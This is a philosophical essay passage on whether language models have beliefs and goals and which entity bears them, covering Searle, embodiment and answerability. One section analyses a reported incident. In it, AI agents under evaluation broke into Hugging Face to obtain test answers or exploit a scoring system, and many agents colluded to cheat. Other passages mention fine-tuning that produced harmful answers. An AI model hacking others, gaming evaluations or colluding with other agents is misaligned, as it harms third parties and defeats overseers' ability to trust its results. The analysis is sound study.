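Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the starting point of these cautious approaches and begin instead with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then add assumptions on which a system with some mental states must have others, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They deny that their argument presupposes functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles.

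They also reject the inference from poor performance to the absence of a mind, calling it the *performance–existence fallacy*. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up, and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans are mindless because they can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

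This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a few silly mistakes prove that a model believes nothing. It is less effective against Davidson's worry, which is about whether we can identify a belief rather than how many mistakes there are. A child who says her imaginary friend is hungry will often set a place for him at dinner, so we can tell what she thinks or is pretending. But if a model's answers change with the wording of the question, we may not be able to say which belief it is supposed to have.

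Block's machine creates a problem for Cappelen and Dever's starting point. To a user, the machine would seem to understand questions as well as ChatGPT does. If they say it does understand, they have to accept that a lookup table has a mind. If they say it only seems to, then a conversation isn't enough to observe that ChatGPT understands, because a conversation with the machine could be identical.

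### What did the Hugging Face attackers want?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing on cybersecurity problems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal the solutions to a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, instead judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) similarly describes the attack as part of the agents' research into exploiting an automated scoring system.

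The break-in itself can't settle this, because agents with either goal might have done it. As with the coin and the right end of the level, we need situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Investigators could look for some of these in the records, and create others by running the same models again in a sealed simulation:

| Situation | If the agents mainly want the answers | If they mainly want to understand the scoring |
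|---|---|---|
| They already have the answers | They lose interest | They keep investigating |
| They already know how the scoring works | They keep looking | They lose interest |
| They come across both | They take the answers and submit them | They study the scoring first |

These predictions hold only if other things are equal. An agent might want the answers because they would reveal how the scoring works, or want to understand the scoring because it has given up on finding the answers. Both could also be means to a high score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. So if a high score was the agents' only route to something else, we might not be able to tell from their behavior whether they wanted the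 score for its own sake.

METR's investigators had limited means of running such tests. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted them to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. The Decoder reports that METR, in its general proposal for investigating such incidents, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and find out what the agents would have done in other circumstances. If a goal consists partly of possible behavior, as some theories hold, investigators need to know what the agents would have done in order to identify their goals.

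The agents also wrote out their reasoning, which is more direct evidence of motive but not necessarily reliable. There was too much of it to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacks. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, said this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. On a behavioral view, an agent's explanation of itself is one more piece of behavior, and we should weigh it against what the agent does, as we would with a person. Smith and colleagues think agents are more promising subjects than chatbots because an agent's actions can contradict its words. They also warn that changing a model's situation may change its beliefs or lead it to play a role, so even a rerun could be hard to interpret.

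The agents may not all have had the same goal. Mother Jones reports that about 1,200 of them worked together to cheat on the tests, dividing the work and sometimes "sacrificing" themselves for the group. Some may have wanted the answers, while others were studying how the tests were scored.

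## Which thing has the beliefs and goals

Suppose two of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on the same weights, and one wanted the answers while the other wanted to understand the scoring. We could say that the weights had both goals, or that each agent had its own. Beliefs raise the same problem, because a company can use one set of weights for many conversations at once.

### A flat-earther and a geologist

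A user asks the assistant to play a flat-earther, and it tells her that the Earth is flat. At the same moment, another user asks it to play a geologist, and the same weights produce the reply that the Earth is very nearly a sphere. Whether the AI believes that the Earth is flat has no clear answer until we say which thing "the AI" refers to. The *bearer* of a belief or goal is the thing that has it, and the table lists four candidates.

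| Bearer | Facts that would fix its beliefs | Theories that favor it | What follows if it believes what it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight file | The weights and code | Theories based on selection, since training acts on weights | One bearer has contradictory beliefs |
| One running conversation | The weights and code, plus that conversation's text and activations | Representationalism, which looks for active internal states | Two bearers disagree |
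| The character | The pattern in what the character says and does, and whatever produces it | Interpretationism, if the character is more coherent than the network | Two bearers disagree |
| The whole system | The weights, program, memory and tools | Interpretationism and success semantics, for tasks that take many steps | It depends on whether the two conversations belong to one system |

If content depends on surroundings or history, we have to add those to the second column in every row.

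### The weight file

Training shapes an AI system's weights, but the weights need not be what has the beliefs. In the same way, natural selection favored certain genes because they helped build frogs that catch flies, but the frog, rather than its genes, represents the fly.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for denying that the model is what has the beliefs and goals. A model is an abstract mathematical function, which might never run on any machine. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would explain what it does.

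The third reason is the most important for our example. Write Bp for "it believes that p", where p is the claim that the Earth is flat. If the weight file believed everything it produced in every role, then:

Bp ∧ B¬p

Believing that the Earth is flat and also believing that it is not flat is different from B(p ∧ ¬p), a single belief that the Earth is both flat and not flat. People sometimes have contradictory beliefs because they have never compared them, so the contradiction alone doesn't prove that the weight file has no beliefs. But because the same weights can simulate almost anyone, the file would have contradictory beliefs about nearly everything people disagree about, and knowing this wouldn't help us predict its next answer.

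It makes more sense to say that the weights store information about both the Earth and what flat-earthers think, just as a historian can know both without contradicting herself. The forum post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports a similar case. After training on documents that said "Qwen3" believed a certain false claim, the network acted as if it believed the claim only when a prompt told it that it was Qwen3. It seems to have learned what a character believes rather than adopted the claim in every context.

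Computer hardware is an even less promising candidate for the thing that has the beliefs and goals, because one chip can process several conversations at once and a conversation can move between data centers.

### One running conversation

Beckmann and Butlin call the model as it runs in one conversation a *virtual instance*, regardless of which chips run it. On this view, the flat-earther's and the geologist's beliefs belong to different virtual instances, so neither instance contradicts itself.

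The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind lasts through a conversation. In a passage quoted in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he imagines one step of a conversation happening in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. He thinks only a written record connects the steps, so users are under the illusion that they are talking to one lasting companion.

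Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the steps in a richer way. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that it can use when processing later tokens. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 such connections, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers to 100 earlier positions. Some attention connections carry something like a plan. For example, as Claude wrote the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" in a poem, attention carried forward a feature for the rhyming word "rabbit".

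They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led the model to describe itself as conscious. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored vectors for its earlier replies, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. They describe this result as preliminary, but it shows how changing only the stored states can change a reply.

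Birch could answer that when a conversation moves to a new server, the server usually rebuilds these vectors from the written record. But rebuilding them also requires the weights, and while the same model will produce almost exactly the same vectors, a different model may not. If the service switches models after "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

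### Chalmers on what users are talking to

Some services switch models during a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers suggests that users are talking to a *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. The thread can continue even if the hardware and the model change. Congdon quotes Chalmers's paper at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025).

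Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes p. An interpretationist would call this a belief, but Chalmers only stipulates what the new term means, and he doesn't claim that threads have beliefs in the full sense. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have them.

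On this proposal, one thread quasi-believes that the Earth is flat and the other that it is round. But if the first user finishes her debate practice and asks the thread to answer as a geologist instead, it will quasi-believe the opposite, though it has received no evidence about the Earth. Congdon objects that if one prompt can reverse a system's quasi-beliefs, they are really predictions about what suits the context. Chalmers could accept this, because his definition doesn't require a quasi-belief to respond to evidence. But then we can say that the thread has quasi-beliefs without knowing whether it believes anything.

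Beckmann and Butlin have a different objection. When the model changes partway through a conversation, the new model's internal states replace the old one's all at once, for no reason that bears on their truth. They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, not a single mind that lasts the whole thread.

### Characters and whoever plays them

Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as role players in *Role play with large language models* (2023). On this view, a model can produce many characters, and we can use words like "believes" to understand a character without supposing that the model shares its beliefs. Dung and Thormann (2026) define role play, as a first approximation, as behaving to some degree like an agent with mental states that one does not have. A flat-earther played by a model believes that the Earth is flat only in the sense that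 Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that comparisons with role play usually presuppose an agent who plays the role. An actor playing Hamlet, for example, has beliefs about the script and wants to perform well. If the network has similar beliefs and aims, the role-play view has shown only that the mind isn't the character's, not that there is no mind. If the network has none, we need another account of what it means for it to "play" a character.

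Keeling and Street argue that the character itself has a mind. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict the game just as well from what Roberta and Callum want and what they believe about their characters as we can by attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard. The players' beliefs and desires also explain what happens when one of them breaks character. Interpretationists therefore have no reason to attribute minds to the queen and the bard as well.

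They think a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and a network's output outside dialogues often makes no psychological sense. So, in their view, the best explanation of the conversation is that the *character* has beliefs and desires. They claim only that interpretationism makes this conclusion plausible, not that interpretationism is true. They also think that a character with little detail, such as one prompted only with "You are a pirate", may not qualify.

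But the flat-earther does seem to have a Roberta, the assistant character that agreed to play him. Suppose the user stops the debate and says she is really flying from Sydney to Santiago and needs to know the distance. It is about 11,000 kilometers, but on the usual flat-earth map, with the North Pole at the center, it is more than 25,000. If the assistant gives her the true figure, its beliefs explain both the performance and the travel advice. By Keeling and Street's own reasoning, we should then attribute a mind to the assistant character and not to the flat-earther. In that case, the character in both conversations believes that the Earth is round.

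Beckmann and Butlin draw a similar line between shallow *roles* and stable *personas*. They report that an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into being Voldemort does not.

Evidence from inside networks is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past. They used truth probes to compare false statements the person would have believed with false ones the person would have rejected. According to the paper's summary on the website of MATS, a research program, prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on the probes' readings. This suggests that the models were only pretending to hold the person's beliefs.

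Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true answers from false ones, even when a prompt told the model to say the opposite of what was true. Then they gave the model a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's readings for questions about consciousness flipped depending on which one was speaking.

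In two other scripted conversations, representations of general facts stayed roughly the same while representations of claims about the topic under discussion reversed. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun had very little effect on the representations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing each side, not changing its beliefs. But their results don't rule out that each character has beliefs of its own, since we might also expect the probe's output to change with the speaker in that case.

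A researcher could test the flat-earther case by checking whether his claim about the Earth registers as true on such a probe, and whether changing the state the probe reads also changes the travel advice. If that state affects only what he says in the debate, it is probably part of a pretence.

Some characters are more stable than roles played on request. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to give harmful answers to 50% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for models trained on secure code. They interpret this as a shift to an "evil" persona. They suggest two ways in which a persona could be a bearer:

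- If each conversation has its own copy, a sudden change of persona replaces one mind with another. But the new mind starts out with access to the old one's stored states, as though it remembered someone else's thoughts.
- If every conversation with the same persona in a given model involves the *same* mind, two users could credibly tell it opposite things about some recent event, and it would then have contradictory beliefs.

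Beckmann and Butlin compare such a mind to a tree whose branches have had different experiences. They don't think contradictory beliefs in two branches are stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person can usually remember her earlier opinion and explain why she gave it up, whereas an AI system in one conversation normally has no access to the other.

### Systems with written memories

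Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for beliefs and desires in the simulated town of Smallville are some of the sentences in each resident's memory file. The program adds what the resident observes to this file. The language model scores the importance of these memories and draws general conclusions from them before it plans the resident's day. The sentences therefore help cause behavior in roughly the way beliefs do, but the whole system would have these beliefs and desires, not the language model alone.

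One objection is that a sentence in a file gets its meaning from people who speak English, just as a map gets its meaning from people who read maps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the sentence guides the resident even if no person ever reads it. But it guides the resident only because the language model can use it. If the model's internal states have no content of their own, the file's content may still come only from people. If those states do have content, the file might be more like a notebook the system consults than a store of its beliefs.

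An agent's memory file can also conflict with what its language model has learned. The booking agent's file might contain the sentence "Parliament has moved to Perth" when its model has learned that Canberra is the capital. Whether the agent believes the sentence depends on whether it relies on that sentence when choosing where to fly, as with something a user has told it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the parts of such a system may get their content through different histories, functions and roles. For example, a state in the language model might get its content from training, while a sentence in the memory file might get its content from the English language.

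This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us what the whole system believes. Suppose a program runs our flat-earther and geologist as two parts of one system, has them debate, and uses a third part to write the user a report. The flat-earther has a state with the content that the Earth is flat, and the geologist has one with the content that it is round. If the report says that the Earth is round, and the system uses only the report when it plans the user's flight, we would naturally say that the system believes the Earth is round. We would say this because of how the parts work together to guide action, which an account of each part's content leaves out.

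## Consciousness, a body, and answering to norms as further requirements

Some philosophers would say that nothing, from the weight file to the whole system, has the beliefs attributed to the assistant. They hold that a believer must meet a further requirement, whether that is being conscious, having a body, or being answerable for what it believes, and that language models do not meet it.

### The Chinese Room

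Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, people outside the room think that someone inside understands Chinese, but the man is only following rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His argument is short:

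1. A program manipulates symbols only according to their shapes.
2. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes is not sufficient for understanding what they mean.
3. So running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

This conclusion doesn't give a necessary condition for understanding, since a system could run a program and understand Chinese because of something else about it. Many naturalists agree with Searle up to this point. Teleosemantics, for example, implies that the assistant's computation has content only because of its history, since the same computation has no content when the file of random weights performs it.

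A common reply is that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that the whole room may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. He does the job of a computer chip, and a chip is a poor candidate for having beliefs. Searle answered that the man could memorize the instructions and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But he might then be running a second mind whose beliefs he doesn't share. That sounds absurd, but no human could memorize enough rules to speak fluent Chinese this way, so it is hard to know how much to trust our reaction.

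Searle later said his conclusion was also about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this. Someone could accept everything Searle said about the room and still think a machine could understand Chinese without being conscious.

### Superman at the ticket desk

In the early 1990s, Searle gave a separate argument for the link, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs. A person can believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Searle called the way a state represents something its *aspectual shape*.

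1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So every state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

On this view, a sleeping woman still believes that Canberra is the capital because she is disposed to think so consciously. If the assistant can't have conscious states, it has no beliefs. Searle thought that only consciousness *could* give a state an aspectual shape, so he was claiming at least a necessary condition, and probably a constitutive one.

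The second premise is doubtful. Suppose an airline bans Superman, and the booking agent refuses to sell him a ticket but sells one to Clark Kent. The agent has two states about the same man, and they have different effects. A naturalist can say that this difference in role is the difference in aspectual shape. Searle would reply that facts about roles never settle how a system represents something. But Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of aspectual shape has consciousness built into it. If we use a more neutral notion, Searle hasn't shown that only consciousness can explain aspectual shape.

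Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no way of spelling out the idea of a disposition to have conscious states makes Searle's conclusion both plausible and strong enough to threaten the unconscious representations that cognitive scientists rely on. It is also unclear how to apply the idea to machines. If engineers could make a network conscious by adding a component, would its states already be potentially conscious before they added it?

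### Why tracking might not be enough

Searle's view belongs to a larger program centered on *phenomenal intentionality*, which is aboutness that consists in conscious experience, or what it is like to be in a certain state. Philosophers in this program contrast their view with *tracking theories*, which explain a state's content by what the state detects, carries information about or otherwise corresponds to. Dretske, Fodor and Millikan count as tracking theorists.

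The basic complaint is that tracking connects a state to a thing without explaining how the thing can be thought about. Tree rings track age, but the tree isn't thinking about its age. Experiencing red, by contrast, seems to guarantee that one represents red.

In *Naturalizing intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget add cases where tracking seems to give the wrong content. Aspartame tastes very different from some molecules that are chemically very similar to it, while a wide variety of chemicals taste bitter. If a taste represented the chemical property it tracks, similar tastes should go with similar chemicals. Mendelovici and Bourget also imagine a duplicate of your brain that appears by chance in a life-sustaining box in space. It tracks nothing because it has no contact with anything outside the box, yet it would seem to start out with many of the same thoughts as you.

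Some philosophers also argue that only experience can explain how a thought can be about one exact operation. Saul Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A network can process only so many digits, so some variant of quus with a higher cutoff agrees with plus on every sum the network can do. The same is true of a person, yet people seem to mean plus. These philosophers say this is possible because thinking of plus feels different from thinking of quus.

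This last argument implies that physicalism is false, which many of the argument's supporters would not want to accept. It assumes that all the physical facts together leave open whether someone means plus. If consciousness settles the matter, then the physical facts don't settle what a person's consciousness is like. A physicalist has to say either that some physical fact does settle the meaning or that meaning is less exact than it seems. Philosophers also disagree about whether abstract thoughts have a distinctive feel at all.

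The argument from taste is better, but Mendelovici and Bourget say that this kind of objection works best for perceptual experience. It has little bearing on the belief that Canberra is the capital. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* answers the basic complaint by saying that whatever explains intentionality is thereby sufficient for it. If a theory explained how states can be wrong, guide action and be open to introspection, it is unclear what else the theory would have to explain. Tracking alone doesn't explain all that, but most naturalists also require the system to use what it tracks.

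Versions of the program differ on whether a believer must itself be conscious:

| View | Where the experience has to be | Could a network without experience have states with content? |
|---|---|---|
| The strong version | In every state that has content | No |
| Searle's version | In conscious states that the system is disposed to have | No |
| Uriah Kriegel's version | In the mind of a possible ideal interpreter | Yes, if the interpreter would give its states that content |
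| The weak version | In some states that have content | Yes |

On Kriegel's version, a network would have only borrowed content, as a map does, but he thinks people's unconscious states get their content in a similar way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even in the strong version, "all" covers only actual states, not all possible ones. The strong version therefore needn't state a constitutive condition. If it only generalizes from people and animals, it is little help in judging the predictor, because a network with content and no experience would be a counterexample to it.

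The program is also strictly compatible with tracking theories. If consciousness turned out to be a kind of tracking, content could depend on both. We would then be back to the naturalist's original question of whether a network does the right kind of tracking.

### Belief with the experience left out

Schwitzgebel argues that people want to know what a friend thinks, not just what she will say and do. If she always praised a new boyfriend while silently thinking him a fool, her praise wouldn't show what she believed. He therefore makes experience part of what belief is, though he counts a system that behaves like a believer but lacks experience as an in-between case.

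Schwitzgebel introduced the term "behavioral belief", which leaves out experience, to describe machines whose consciousness is disputed. Suppose a nursing robot keeps a patient's pills in a certain drawer, and someone secretly moves them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to that drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anybody has moved them. It would be very natural to say that the robot *thought* the pills were there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually call the robot's state "belief" without qualification and use other words for whatever depends on consciousness.

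In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, in sharp contrast to views on which these states require consciousness.

Schwitzgebel's proposal doesn't refute Searle, who could say that the robot's behavioral beliefs are about pills only because we interpret them that way. But it shows that much can be settled without refuting him. A nurse who wants to predict which drawer the robot will open needs to know its behavioral beliefs. The robot's consciousness may matter a great deal, however, to whether it is wrong to deceive it.

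### Does a believer need a body?

The robot has an obvious advantage over a chatbot, since it can open the drawer. If belief requires dispositions to act bodily in a shared world, Schwitzgebel notes, a purely text-based model could never believe anything. A similar argument applies to content:

1. A state is about cups only if it guides what the system does with cups, and the system can sense the results.
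2. A text-only model neither senses cups nor acts on them.
3. So none of its states is about cups.

The first premise is attractive because sensing and acting give a system a way to find out that it is wrong. A person who reaches for a cup that isn't there soon notices. As a strict requirement, though, the premise excludes too much, because people have beliefs about quarks and ancient cities that they can neither see nor touch. To allow for these beliefs, the premise would have to require only that a believer can sense and act on some things, and that its beliefs about other things depend on that sensing and acting.

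Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers" challenge this weaker version. These imaginary creatures are rooted to the ground and unable to move, but they sense the weather and think about it. Most people find it natural to say that they have beliefs. If that is right, action isn't a constitutive condition of belief. If the brain in the box also has beliefs, that suggests sensing isn't one either.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about reference from their vector grounding argument. They claim that having a body and several kinds of input, such as images as well as text, is neither necessary nor sufficient. The claim that these are not necessary depends on their argument that fine-tuning can connect a text-only model's states to the world, so anyone who rejects that argument can reject the claim too. The claim that they are not sufficient is easier to defend, because a model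 that receives images could still represent only patterns of pixels, and the language model in SayCan gained no new functions from the robot attached to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer robots are a more interesting case. Engineers train "vision-language-action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, on combinations of images, language, the robot's bodily states, sequences of movements and descriptions of tasks. As with RT-2, training can favor an internal state because it helps the robot handle cups. On a teleosemantic view, that is a much better reason to say the state is about cups than any amount of text about cups.

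How much better depends on the training. If training rewards the model only for reproducing recorded movements, it preserves a state because that state helps the model match the recording, as with the network that copied the booking agent. The cup's position still matters, because the recorded movements succeeded only when they suited it. But this training doesn't correct the model when its own movement knocks the cup over. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts would add this correction.

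A body also helps only with states about things the body interacts with. A kitchen robot may have states about cups that meet the strictest of these demands, while its states about Canberra still depend entirely on text. If a body matters because it lets the world correct the system, the booking agent already has something similar. It acts on an airline's website, checks the result and tries again, so anyone who insists on limbs needs a further reason.

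### Answering for what one believes

When a man says that Parliament meets in Canberra, other people can ask how he knows. He should then defend the claim or withdraw it, and he can't then say it meets in Sydney without explaining himself. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which everyone keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and are entitled to claim.

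Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, builds a requirement for content on this idea. In outline:

1. To have content of one's own is to have commitments that one owns and can be held answerable for.
2. Language models aren't answerable in this way.
3. So the content of their states is borrowed.

The first premise is about what having content *is*, so the condition is constitutive. Tortoreto accepts that a language model does far more with borrowed content than a map does, because it produces new sentences that suit their context. The paper also compares models with people's implicit beliefs. In both cases the vehicle is spread over many parts of the system, comes from statistical learning and is hard to inspect. The remaining difference, which Tortoreto calls the *answerability gap*, is that a person is answerable for her implicit beliefs. Tortoreto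 says this gap has nothing to do with consciousness or biology.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models (2025)* similarly argues that a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has made no commitment it is prepared to defend. But the paper also claims that commitments presuppose conscious agency, and if so, answerability isn't a separate requirement from consciousness.

Assistants seem to play some of the game. If a user objects to the answer "Sydney", the assistant can withdraw it and explain why Canberra is correct. It can also tell her that she is contradicting something she said earlier, which looks like keeping score. *Asymmetric Communication (2026)* argues that the system keeps no score, and that people assess its outputs within their own scorekeeping. It also argues that a position in the game is a standing that human practice confers, not a capacity that a system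 has or lacks. Researchers could test the first claim by seeing how an assistant handles commitments in a long argument. If the second is right, no test of the assistant could settle whether it has a position in the game, and its standing might change just because people began to treat it differently.

Tortoreto describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as calibrating a model to norms that reside with people rather than in the model. Correcting something isn't the same as holding it answerable, since a jeweler can correct a slow watch without expecting it to give reasons. But parents correct a child long before she can give reasons, and this is part of how she learns to give them. Training by correction might likewise help to produce a system that is answerable to norms.

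Such a system would have to respond to the reasons behind a correction. An assistant that gives up a right answer whenever a user sounds annoyed is responding to the annoyance rather than to a reason. The system would also have to keep its commitments. If an assistant withdraws "Sydney" in one conversation and repeats it in the next, it is hard to say who withdrew it. A lasting memory would help if the system used it. Tortoreto calls the gap "architectural, not metaphysical" and says that a sufficiently different system could close it.

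Dogs are a problem for the answerability requirement. A dog that runs to its bowl seems to believe that there is food in it, but nobody can ask the dog for its reasons. If the dog has beliefs, answerability isn't necessary for belief. Tortoreto could say that the dog has only a simpler state. But then a language model might have that state too, and it might be enough to explain the model's behavior.

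Even if answerability isn't necessary for belief, it may matter to people who rely on an assistant. Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that if machines can't be responsible for what they do, this affects when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. A thermometer isn't responsible for anything either, but its reading can still be a good reason to take a coat because the thermometer is reliable. An assistant's statements would need the same sort of support.

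### Do the theories assume what they should explain?

Explaining content by commitments risks being circular, because a commitment already has content. Wu (2026) makes a related objection to several leading theories in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu argues that they explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything only by describing a system that already represents something.

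Wu is concerned with states that are about something, that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire, isn't enough. Wu accepts that language models compress the statistics of a text, but that isn't enough either.

The charge takes a different form for each theory. Fodor thought learning a concept by testing hypotheses requires already having the concept, because it has to appear in the hypothesis. So his theory can't explain how a system gets its first concepts by learning. Wu agrees that natural selection presupposes no representation, but says teleosemantics also needs a mechanism that uses a state *as* a guide to something. Explaining where that use came from seems to require an earlier system with the same ability, which would need the same explanation.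 Even radical enactivists, who think basic cognition involves no representations, admit that explaining how states with content arise is a hard problem.

Every explanation leaves something unexplained, but Wu thinks these explanations assume what they are meant to explain. Biologists could use genes to explain inheritance before they knew what genes were made of, but they couldn't explain how the first self-copying molecule appeared by saying that something copied it.

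Teleosemanticists have a good answer. We can describe how a frog's snapping mechanism uses its signal, and why frogs still have the mechanism, without mentioning content. Early versions of the mechanism could have been much cruder, and none of them had to understand the signal. Wu would ask why this counts as representing. Teleosemanticists can reply that this is what representing is, just as water is H₂O, and that claim isn't circular even if it is false.

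Wu's target may also be too demanding. A frog that snaps at pellets all its life never detects its mistake. If something counts as an error only when the system's own organization detects it, the frog's signal may not count as one, though it is the standard example of what teleosemantics explains.

The argument about language models is weaker. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which changes in wording or unfamiliar content caused models to make reasoning errors, and considers the results consistent with the view that the models only track statistics. Wu doesn't claim to have proved that models lack representations. But people also reason worse about unfamiliar content. And when researchers edited the board inside Othello-GPT or the taxi's position in the Manhattan network, the output changed to suit the new position, which is at least some evidence of the right kind of use.

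Networks may be the best place to study how representation begins, because engineers can save a network's weights throughout training, while nobody recorded the evolution of the frog's visual system. Othello-GPT has a usable board only after training, so researchers could find out when a probe first recovers the board, when editing it first changes the moves, and whether these happen together. They would still need a theory to decide which of these changes, if any, was the start of representation.

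Wu's charge matters most here for new kinds of system. Theorists developed their rules for assigning content mainly by considering animals, which they already agreed had states that represent something, and asked only what those states represent. Applying such a rule to the predictor may show that if a certain state represents anything, it represents dogs rather than wolves. Hardly anyone disputes that a frog has states that represent something, but whether the predictor does is a large part of the dispute. The rule can settle that question only if meeting the theory's conditions is sufficient for representing at all.
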